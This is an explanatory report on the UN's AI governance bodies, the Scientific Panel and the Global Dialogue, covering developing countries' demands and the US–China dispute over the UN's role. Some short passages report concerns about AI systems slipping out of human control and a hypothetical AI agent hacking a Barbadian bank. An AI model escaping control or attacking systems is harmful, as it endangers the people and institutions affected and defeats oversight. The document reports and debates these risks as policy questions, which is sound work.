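# The United Nations in AI governance and the US–China dispute over its role

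## What has the UN set up to govern AI, and how does it work?

The United Nations (UN) works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through two new institutions. AI governance here means the laws, standards, institutions and informal agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who report once a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of all UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society groups also taking part. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, created both institutions on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325.

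Neither institution can make binding rules, but governments disagree sharply over where they should discuss AI, whose evidence they should use, and who may write norms later. China argues for UN-centred governance, with the UN as the main place where states discuss and agree on international norms for AI. The United States rejects that idea. Developing countries mostly negotiate through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 countries that China usually works alongside. They have pressed above all for capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI.

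### What a General Assembly resolution can and cannot do

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states. The Assembly cannot legislate for them or enforce what it recommends, as a guide by the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research centre, explains. The exception is the UN's budget, according to the children's rights organisation CRIN. A government or company that ignores a resolution on AI therefore breaks no law. The same is true of the *Global Digital Compact* (the Compact), a wider agreement on digital policy that member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a resolution.

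The Assembly has more power within the UN itself. It can create a body, appoint its members and assign work to the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff. When it establishes a scientific panel, the panel exists even if some governments object. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so neither the United States nor China can block a text alone, though each can in the Security Council.

Delegates often adopt a text by consensus, meaning without a vote. This requires only that no state asks for a vote, so a state can let a text pass while disliking much of it. In a recorded vote, the UN lists each state's position.

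E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* discusses critics' long-standing charge that the Assembly is a talking shop whose decisions reflect the lowest common denominator. Its resolutions still matter, partly because once states have accepted a phrase, diplomats carry it into later texts, where it is hard to reopen. For example, a passage in Resolution 79/325 on how UN agencies should support capacity-building repeats much of a paragraph from a resolution China sponsored the year before. The later version is softer, since the 2024 text "calls upon" the agencies to do the work, while the 2025 text "encourages" them to take account of the Panel's and the Dialogue's contributions when they do it.

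### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the first of the two preparatory AI resolutions, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024 as *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. More than 120 other states co-sponsored it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The text stresses human rights in the design and use of AI, and encourages states to develop their own regulatory and governance approaches. The American delegate introduced it by saying that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, but eighteen months later the US position at the UN was close to the opposite.

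The UN then adopted China's resolution on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu described the American resolution as more general and China's as focused on capacity-building. In the same remarks, he attacked a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

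In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly mostly addresses ways to build AI capacity. It encourages richer states to share knowledge, train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a stock UN phrase that leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In one short paragraph, it supports the UN in "playing a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation". This role is narrower than UN-centred governance of AI because it concerns development aid, but the paragraph put the word "central" into a text on AI that the United States had accepted.

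### The advisory body's report, and what governments kept of it

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (the advisory body) recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Secretary-General António Guterres convened the advisory body in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served in a personal capacity. The report came out on 19 September 2024 with the support of a majority of members, none of whom had to endorse every point.

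Its best-known finding is a count. The advisory body took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and asked which countries had joined each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies
- the AI principles of the G20
- the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a G7 ministers' statement
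- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the Western group.

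The count has limits. The seven countries that had joined every initiative were the members of the G7, because only they could sign a G7 statement. The advisory body also left out UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and it did not count a country as taking part in an initiative that it had joined only through the European Union or the African Union. Still, a country needed only one endorsement to be counted as taking part, and 118 had none. China is not one of the 118, because it belongs to the G20.

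The advisory body made seven recommendations to fill this and other gaps. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September, three days after the final report was published, so they had negotiated it in parallel. The table compares what the experts recommended with what states agreed to.

| Advisory body's recommendation | The Compact, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
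| Scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | Commitment to establish it | 40 members, one annual report, optional thematic briefs | Survived |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Commitment to start it | Once a year, for up to two days | Survived, but smaller |
| Exchange for AI standards | Appeal to standards bodies to collaborate | Nothing on technical standards | Disappeared |
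| Network of capacity-building centres | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing mechanisms | A topic for the Dialogue and encouragement to UN agencies | Weakened |
| Global fund for AI | Request for voluntary financing options | No fund | Weakened to a study of options |
| Global framework for AI training data | Working group on data governance in general | Open data as a topic for the Dialogue | Weakened |
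| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Request for a proposal for a digital coordination office | Support from existing UN staff | Replaced by a broader office |

The proposals that survived cost little and commit no government to anything, and the others were scaled back. The advisory body had wanted an independently governed fund that would take money, computing time and data from public and private donors and pass them to countries without their own. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take that idea into account. A United Nations document shows that he reported back to the Assembly with options, but Resolution 79/325 created no fund. On data, the advisory body focused on AI training data, including definitions, provenance, model contracts and trusts that could share data safely. Governments instead asked a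 working group under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to address data governance as a whole. The proposed AI office became part of a request for a body to coordinate all the UN's digital work, which led to today's UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

The advisory body did not propose a new international agency for AI, although its terms of reference had told it to consider one. It wrote that in its consultations the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Nuclear energy depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials that states largely control, while the strongest AI capabilities are spread across companies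 and countries.

This decision was provisional. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed developments that might justify reopening the question: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it considered absent from the systems of 2024. It warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could leave any response too late. In the meantime, it suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests, and that states could use the policy dialogue to report serious AI incidents voluntarily. Resolution 79/325 provides for neither the quarterly digests nor the incident reports. The Panel could still choose to write a thematic brief on the subject, but the resolution gives it no specific duty to monitor these developments.

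### How Resolution 79/325 works

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which took most of a year. The result was a four-page text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two institutions, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "minimum common denominator" outcome that reflected unresolved disagreements. The United States seems to have shown some restraint in letting the text pass by consensus. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

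Appointment to the Panel has four steps. The first is a public call for applications, with published criteria. The call was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' FAQ on the Panel. Candidates had to fill in a form, email a résumé in English of at most three pages, and disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality.

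Next, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, whose names he announced on 4 February 2026. Under the resolution, he had to weigh expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, and geographic and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments, but governments were not given seats. UN employees could not serve, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that Germany and the United States, for instance, each had the maximum of two people on the list.

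Finally, the General Assembly appoints the members. It did so in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The 19 women and 21 men serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029. They elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and the co-chairs must be split between the developed and the developing world. In March 2026 they chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

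The limit on affiliation applies to each employer separately, so it does not cap the number of members from the technology industry as a whole. Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries' bloc. Members must keep disclosing their interests while they serve, but the resolution does not specify what should happen if a disclosure reveals a serious conflict.

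The Panel's main product is an annual summary report. The report synthesises existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula familiar from climate science. For example, the experts may report how well a safeguard works but may not tell governments to require it. They can also issue thematic briefs when they think it necessary, set up working groups and consult outsiders informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views.

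They present the annual report at the Dialogue. This meeting lasts at most two days and takes place alongside some existing UN event, in Geneva and New York by turns. The 2026 session accompanied the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and the 2027 session will accompany a forum on science and technology in New York. The programme combines a plenary open to governments and other participants, a segment for senior government representatives, the Panel's presentation and thematic discussions. The permitted subjects are broad:

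- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity gaps
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between national approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics; for 2026 they were the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. After the meeting they draft a summary. States do not negotiate or sign this summary, as they would a declaration, so a government can freely disown any sentence in it.

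The resolution makes one exception to this pattern of talks without an agreed text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. The result feeds into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The common understandings would not be binding either, but they would give diplomats negotiated wording to reuse.

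None of this covers military AI. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the scope of the Compact. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, the limit applied to the Panel and the Dialogue themselves, and it stayed in the final text. It will be hard to apply in practice. The advisory body had observed that civilian and military uses are easy to separate in aviation or shipping but not in general-purpose AI, where the same model can serve both.

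Funding is also limited. The Assembly can bind states on the UN's budget, but it asked for no additional money. The Secretary-General must support both institutions "within existing resources", and anything further depends on voluntary contributions, which the resolution requires to be public. Governments also left the staffing vague. According to Oweke, they did not want to entrust the Panel to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and turned instead to a working group that spans the UN agencies. The Office nevertheless coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN says that the secretariat's role is to support the Panel, and that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

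### How the Panel differs from the climate panel

The largest gap in Resolution 79/325 is in the Panel's procedure. The UN General Assembly did not specify how members should select evidence, who should review drafts, how the Panel should settle disagreements or who should approve the final report. This omission is unusual compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the advisory body had cited as a useful model.

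At the IPCC, member governments meet in a plenary that decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports, and a smaller bureau administers them. Governments help to define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the scientists keep responsibility for the evidence. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The AI Panel reports every year and has no plenary of governments, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs must both devise and administer the rules. Governments do not approve any part of its report. According to Oweke, governments had already fought over how much influence they should have on the Panel and could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that does not set out procedures.

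The AI Panel's annual timetable is faster than the IPCC's seven-year cycle, which would be useless for AI because descriptions of the leading systems go out of date within months. The Panel also doesn't need government approval, so no state can strike out a finding it dislikes. Oweke notes that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has accepted an IPCC summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it afterwards, and the AI Panel's findings lack that protection. The annual timetable also leaves no room for the long review of drafts that gives IPCC reports much of their scientific weight. The Panel therefore has to earn trust by showing how it works, and in July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it had not yet explained how it secures its independence.

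The two panels also report to very different audiences. The advisory body compared the relationship between its proposed panel and dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the annual UN climate conference. At that conference, the parties to a treaty meet to govern it and negotiate decisions. The AI experts present their findings to the Dialogue, which is not part of a treaty and only has to produce a summary by its chairs.

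## What do developing countries want from the UN, and what have they obtained?

The Group of 77 and China stated its demands at the two General Assembly meetings that created the Panel and appointed its members. On 26 August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", according to the United Nations. He named sovereignty, equity and transparency as principles, and said nobody should read the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations as a retreat from its core priorities of capacity-building and meaningful participation. On 12 February 2026, Uruguay's delegate recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in decisions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Both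 delegates presented AI chiefly as a development tool that could improve public services, education and health.

These demands are in tension because sovereignty means that each state decides its own AI policy, while a comprehensive international framework would limit what a state may do at home. Opponents of the UN process can also appeal to sovereignty, as the American delegate did at the February meeting in citing it as a reason to object to the Panel.

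### The gap in computing power

Developing countries ask for capacity-building because AI hardware is very unequally distributed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. All other countries, including Japan and the rich economies of Europe, share the remaining 10% or so, which is less than China has alone. China negotiates alongside developing countries, but it could also supply them with hardware.

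The figures cover only the largest machines, so they are a better guide to who can train leading models than to who can use AI. A hospital without a supercomputer can rent computing power over the internet or run a small open model on its own equipment. But renting leaves it dependent on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's export rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel sees the divide in countries' ability to influence how AI develops as well as in their access to it.

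Many governments also lack the institutions to plan for AI. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

### The dispute over who may guide the Panel

The bloc's demand for inclusion caused a dispute over the Panel in the 2025 negotiations. Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* identifies Oweke, then at Kenya's UN mission, as the bloc's lead negotiator, so his account comes from one side of the talks. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating the Panel's experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give it administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.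 Governments widely agreed on protecting the Panel from large technology companies, and they also wanted to keep UN agencies, which compete with each other for mandates and donations, out of its substantive work.

The case for the bloc's position starts with Oweke's argument that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and represent their circumstances, and that experts who work in complete isolation from governments can become irrelevant to them. If forty experts chose their own topics and spent a year on the risks of the most advanced models, a government that wants to know whether an AI tool can diagnose crop disease in its farmers' own language might find nothing useful in the report and ignore it. The IPCC's record suggests that some government involvement is compatible with serious science. Excluding governments also does not remove outside interests, since some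 of the Panel's members work for technology firms.

The opposing case is that control over procedure can become control over findings, because whoever sets the rules on evidence, review and conflicts of interest affects what a report can conclude, even without editing it. Many of the governments that would share this control are authoritarian, and some would have reasons to soften a chapter on surveillance or censorship. CSIS raises this concern that non-democratic states could influence the process. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended open nominations and a core committee of experts with no direct ties to government or industry.

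Nominations alone can cause disagreement. In February 2026, Ukraine abstained in the vote to appoint the Panel because of an expert nominated by Russia. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank.

The argument that governments would ignore an unrepresentative panel seems strong, mainly as a reason to draw members from more countries. It is a weaker reason to let governments guide those members once they are appointed. Resolution 79/325 took roughly this approach, requiring geographic balance but giving governments no power to guide members. Eight of the 40 members are African, according to iAfrikan's *The Quiet Rise of African Intelligence*. Africa therefore has a fifth of the seats, compared with 28% of the UN's member states and a little under a fifth of the world's people.

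Governments can raise their priorities when the Panel briefs the Assembly, as it did on 19 June (United Nations, 2026), but the Panel does not have to follow them. In February, Britain's delegate urged the Panel's members to build trust in another way, by agreeing on and publishing procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Financing for capacity-building

In July 2025, Guterres answered the Compact's request for voluntary financing options with a report that sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little usable data and few trained people, while tier 4 countries build leading models. Private investors mostly avoid the two lowest tiers because the returns are too low for the risk. Guterres therefore took up the advisory body's idea of a global fund, which would pool donations and spend them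 mainly on countries in the lowest tiers.

He suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to pay for a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some computing power, data and skills, the ability to reuse existing models, and a national strategy. Over two to four years, this would lift a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1, where governments and universities run early AI projects. An even split among the 92 member states that the UN classes as vulnerable would give each about $11 million to $33 million. Such sums could significantly improve training and basic infrastructure, but they would barely change the distribution of the largest supercomputers.

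Guterres offered several ways to raise the money beyond ordinary donations:

- Technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would yield $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion.
- Donors could make binding pledges over many years, and a treasury manager could sell bonds against those pledges so that the fund could spend the money early. The vaccine alliance Gavi already uses this method.
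- Creditors could cancel debts if the debtor country spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.

His model for the first option was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The comparison makes the option look stronger than it is, because governments imposed that charge, while the technology companies would contribute voluntarily. The bonds have a similar weakness, because investors will buy them only after donors have made binding pledges.

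It is unclear whether large funds announced elsewhere will fill the gap. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, but Guterres cautioned that the source of the money was unclear in several recent announcements. He also calculated that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing.

Guterres's own fund advanced slowly. In September 2025, he said he would soon begin consultations on it, according to the United Nations. In February 2026, he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July, he promised to present recommendations soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI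 safety in Bridgetown, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). No government or company appears to have pledged money to it by early December 2026, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the month. The UN's public tracker, *Objective 5.9*, nevertheless lists the milestone on financing options as "completed", because it only required submitting the report.

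The UN has a small fund for digital projects in general. Donors had committed $8.6 million to it by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the $3 billion target, and the money also has to cover public digital systems and open-source software, not only AI governance. Donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, but not the United States or China. The fund also seeks donations to support the Panel and to bring a limited number of people from developing countries to the Dialogue, so their attendance depends partly on donors.

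A network of national training and research centres has made more progress, perhaps because it needs less new money. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the idea, and 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Rwanda and Vietnam, had nominated institutions by the New Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July, Guterres counted more than 20. A nomination shows that a country is willing to take part, but not how many people its centre will train or who will pay.

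### What the 2026 consultations can show

Before the first Dialogue, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

The form, which the OECD (2026) published with its own answers, listed seven themes from Resolution 79/325 and let each respondent choose up to four. A respondent could choose both safety and capacity-building, and the form did not measure how strongly anyone felt about either. Respondents also chose whether to answer the open call, which IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes. An advocacy network can encourage dozens of members to write in, while a small foreign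 ministry may not have anyone free to do so. If governments answered in proportion to their numbers, about seven in ten of their responses came from the bloc, and the government ranking would largely reflect the bloc's known position.

The results are still some evidence that the Dialogue's participants want different things from it, because governments and other respondents gave different priorities when asked the same question. But they are poor evidence of what people in developing countries want, or of how either group would trade safety against capacity.

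The two aims also overlap. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a country that lacks the capacity to test AI systems in its own languages is less safe. The Panel highlighted the value of such tests in a brief on capacity-building released on 22 November 2026, according to allAfrica. Some civil society groups asked for money too. GSA's *Written submission to the UNGD* (2026) proposes building on the global fund and tracking how donors finance capacity-building.

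### Differences within the bloc

The bloc takes a common position in the Assembly, but its members' policies differ considerably. Kenya has worked hardest to make the UN process succeed. It supplied the bloc's lead negotiator, and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that the challenge was to make the Global South a "key architect" of AI governance, according to Citizen Digital. Among the other members, Paraguay voted with the United States against the Panel's appointment in February 2026, and Tunisia abstained.

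Costa Rica and El Salvador, which both held leading roles in the UN process, have also backed an American alternative. In June 2026, they joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, as did Argentina, Chile and Panama, according to Tanner and colleagues. The two choices are compatible for a small economy, since the UN can give it a voice and an American partnership may bring investment. China's offer has drawn only part of the developing world, with 29 countries signing the WAICO agreement.

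Barbados is a counterexample to the view that developing countries put capacity before safety. At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a leading AI company should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying them.

### Demands met, partly met and unmet

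The bloc has come closest to getting what it wanted on inclusion. The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, since every member state could take part in the Assembly's 2024 AI resolutions, but it probably holds for specialised meetings on AI. In a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw Geneva as the first genuine chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

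The bloc also won its development focus, at least formally. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, points out that the Panel's mandate includes informing and improving capacity-building. The AI divide was one of the Dialogue's four themes in Geneva. Neither institution can bind anyone, so the bloc's members keep their sovereignty for now, but they also lack the comprehensive framework that Uruguay's delegate described.

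On the Panel, developing countries obtained broad membership and regular briefings but not the guidance they had sought.

Developing countries have obtained the least on capacity-building, which the bloc called a core priority. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, and equitable access was a prominent theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the global fund still has no known donors. At Bridgetown, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Their call to action likewise only appealed for more investment in the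 Global South.

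## Why does China want the UN at the centre, and why does the United States refuse?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagree over whether the UN should govern AI. The United States has reversed its position since 2024. China has kept largely the same position since 2023, but it has also founded its own AI organisation and made a separate deal with the United States about AI incidents.

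### How the American position changed

Until 2025, the United States helped build most international agreements on AI. CSIS recounts that it endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, both during Donald Trump's first term. Under Joe Biden, it backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and led the first General Assembly resolution on AI. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, used his speech there to thank the United States for its leadership on AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

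Two months later, the second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, later recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In July 2025, the administration criticised international AI governance in its AI Action Plan. American officials did not yet reject global governance outright, however, and in August they let Resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. On 24 September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). The next day, the United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue,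 though Microsoft and Meta took part.

On 12 February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Another 72 member states did not vote. The United States was still isolated, as many of its allies publicly welcomed the Panel. According to the United Nations, the European Union, Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea all joined one such statement.

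The United States still takes part in UN discussions of AI, but opposes anything that might lead to rules. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, to the Dialogue's first session in July, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

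### The American reasons

The Trump administration's main argument is about innovation. In the Action Plan, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. There is a good case for the first complaint, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. When countries choose different rules, each can see what the others gain or lose. A single global rule would prevent that comparison and could soon go out of date.

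The administration takes a similar approach at home, so hostility to the UN does not fully explain its position. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, but the order rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues explain. The administration's argument is strongest against binding rules, but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make any, and an annual report cannot delay the release of a model.

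The American delegate began with sovereignty in February 2026. Kratsios's warning about drift strengthens what otherwise seems a strange objection to bodies that cannot bind anyone, because the "common understandings" due in 2027 could shape later texts. A state that expects to dislike the result has some reason to object at the start. But it also has a reason to send its best negotiators, since a government that takes little part in the talks has less influence over the wording.

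The delegate also called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the UN to return to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. This objection is probably the weakest of the American reasons, because AI affects all three missions. France, which convened the September 2026 Council meeting, argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The United States had also made human rights central to its own 2024 resolution.

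American officials have better evidence for their concern about Chinese influence. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms have helped to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries have adopted, and that China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving. A government that distrusts China's intentions could reasonably fear similar Chinese influence over rules for AI in general.

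It is less clear that withdrawing helps. The administration's Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy, but CSIS observes that Kratsios has tried to reduce the role of those bodies altogether. That could work if most other governments also turned away from the UN, but the February vote suggests that they won't.

These arguments reflect a disagreement about risk. In 2025, Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". If he is right, international safety rules would impose burdens and bring few benefits. The heads of two leading American AI companies disagree with him. At the Council meeting in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people could lose control of the future to AI (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms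 tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with a new global structure.

The United States accepts some international cooperation on AI. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies against some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September, ministers from the G20, which the United States chaired that year, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that covered standards and workforce training. China's representatives joined the statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI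 empire for the global south* (2026). The administration seems willing to discuss AI with other governments, including China's, when it can set the agenda.

### What China has asked for

China's requests have been more consistent. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China followed it with its 2024 resolution on capacity-building. In July 2025, three days after the American plan, China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance and links rule-making to closing the digital divide.

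Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios in September 2025. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), he cited Xi's initiative as the guide for global governance and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers". Ma wanted countries to develop norms and standards by consensus, and promised "concrete steps" to carry out the Compact and the 2024 resolution. In February 2026, after the vote on the Panel, China's delegate urged the Panel's members to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

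Ambassador Fu Cong gave a fuller set of proposals to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, which Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) summarises:

- Countries should choose their AI technology freely, without pressure to take sides or join exclusive "small circles".
- Governments should improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, and stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it.
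- Armed forces should avoid an AI arms race and keep the final decision in human hands.
- The UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries.
- Countries should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and soon agree on a global framework with broad support.

In Xinhua's account, Fu proposed no inspections of AI models and no limits on what companies may build. UN-centred governance of this kind would give every government a say over common principles while leaving China free to regulate its own companies as it likes.

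### Why China takes this position

CSIS explains China's stance partly as a search for soft power, especially as the United States withdraws from international discussions. The withdrawal can't be the original reason, because China took its position earlier, and in 2024 the United States supported China's resolution. But China has since taken advantage of the American absence. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, Capelouto saw a massive Chinese delegation promote free Chinese models to the rest of the world while the heads of the leading American AI labs were absent. In a side room, a Chinese-led alliance called the Group of Friends of Global Governance pitched the models to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia.

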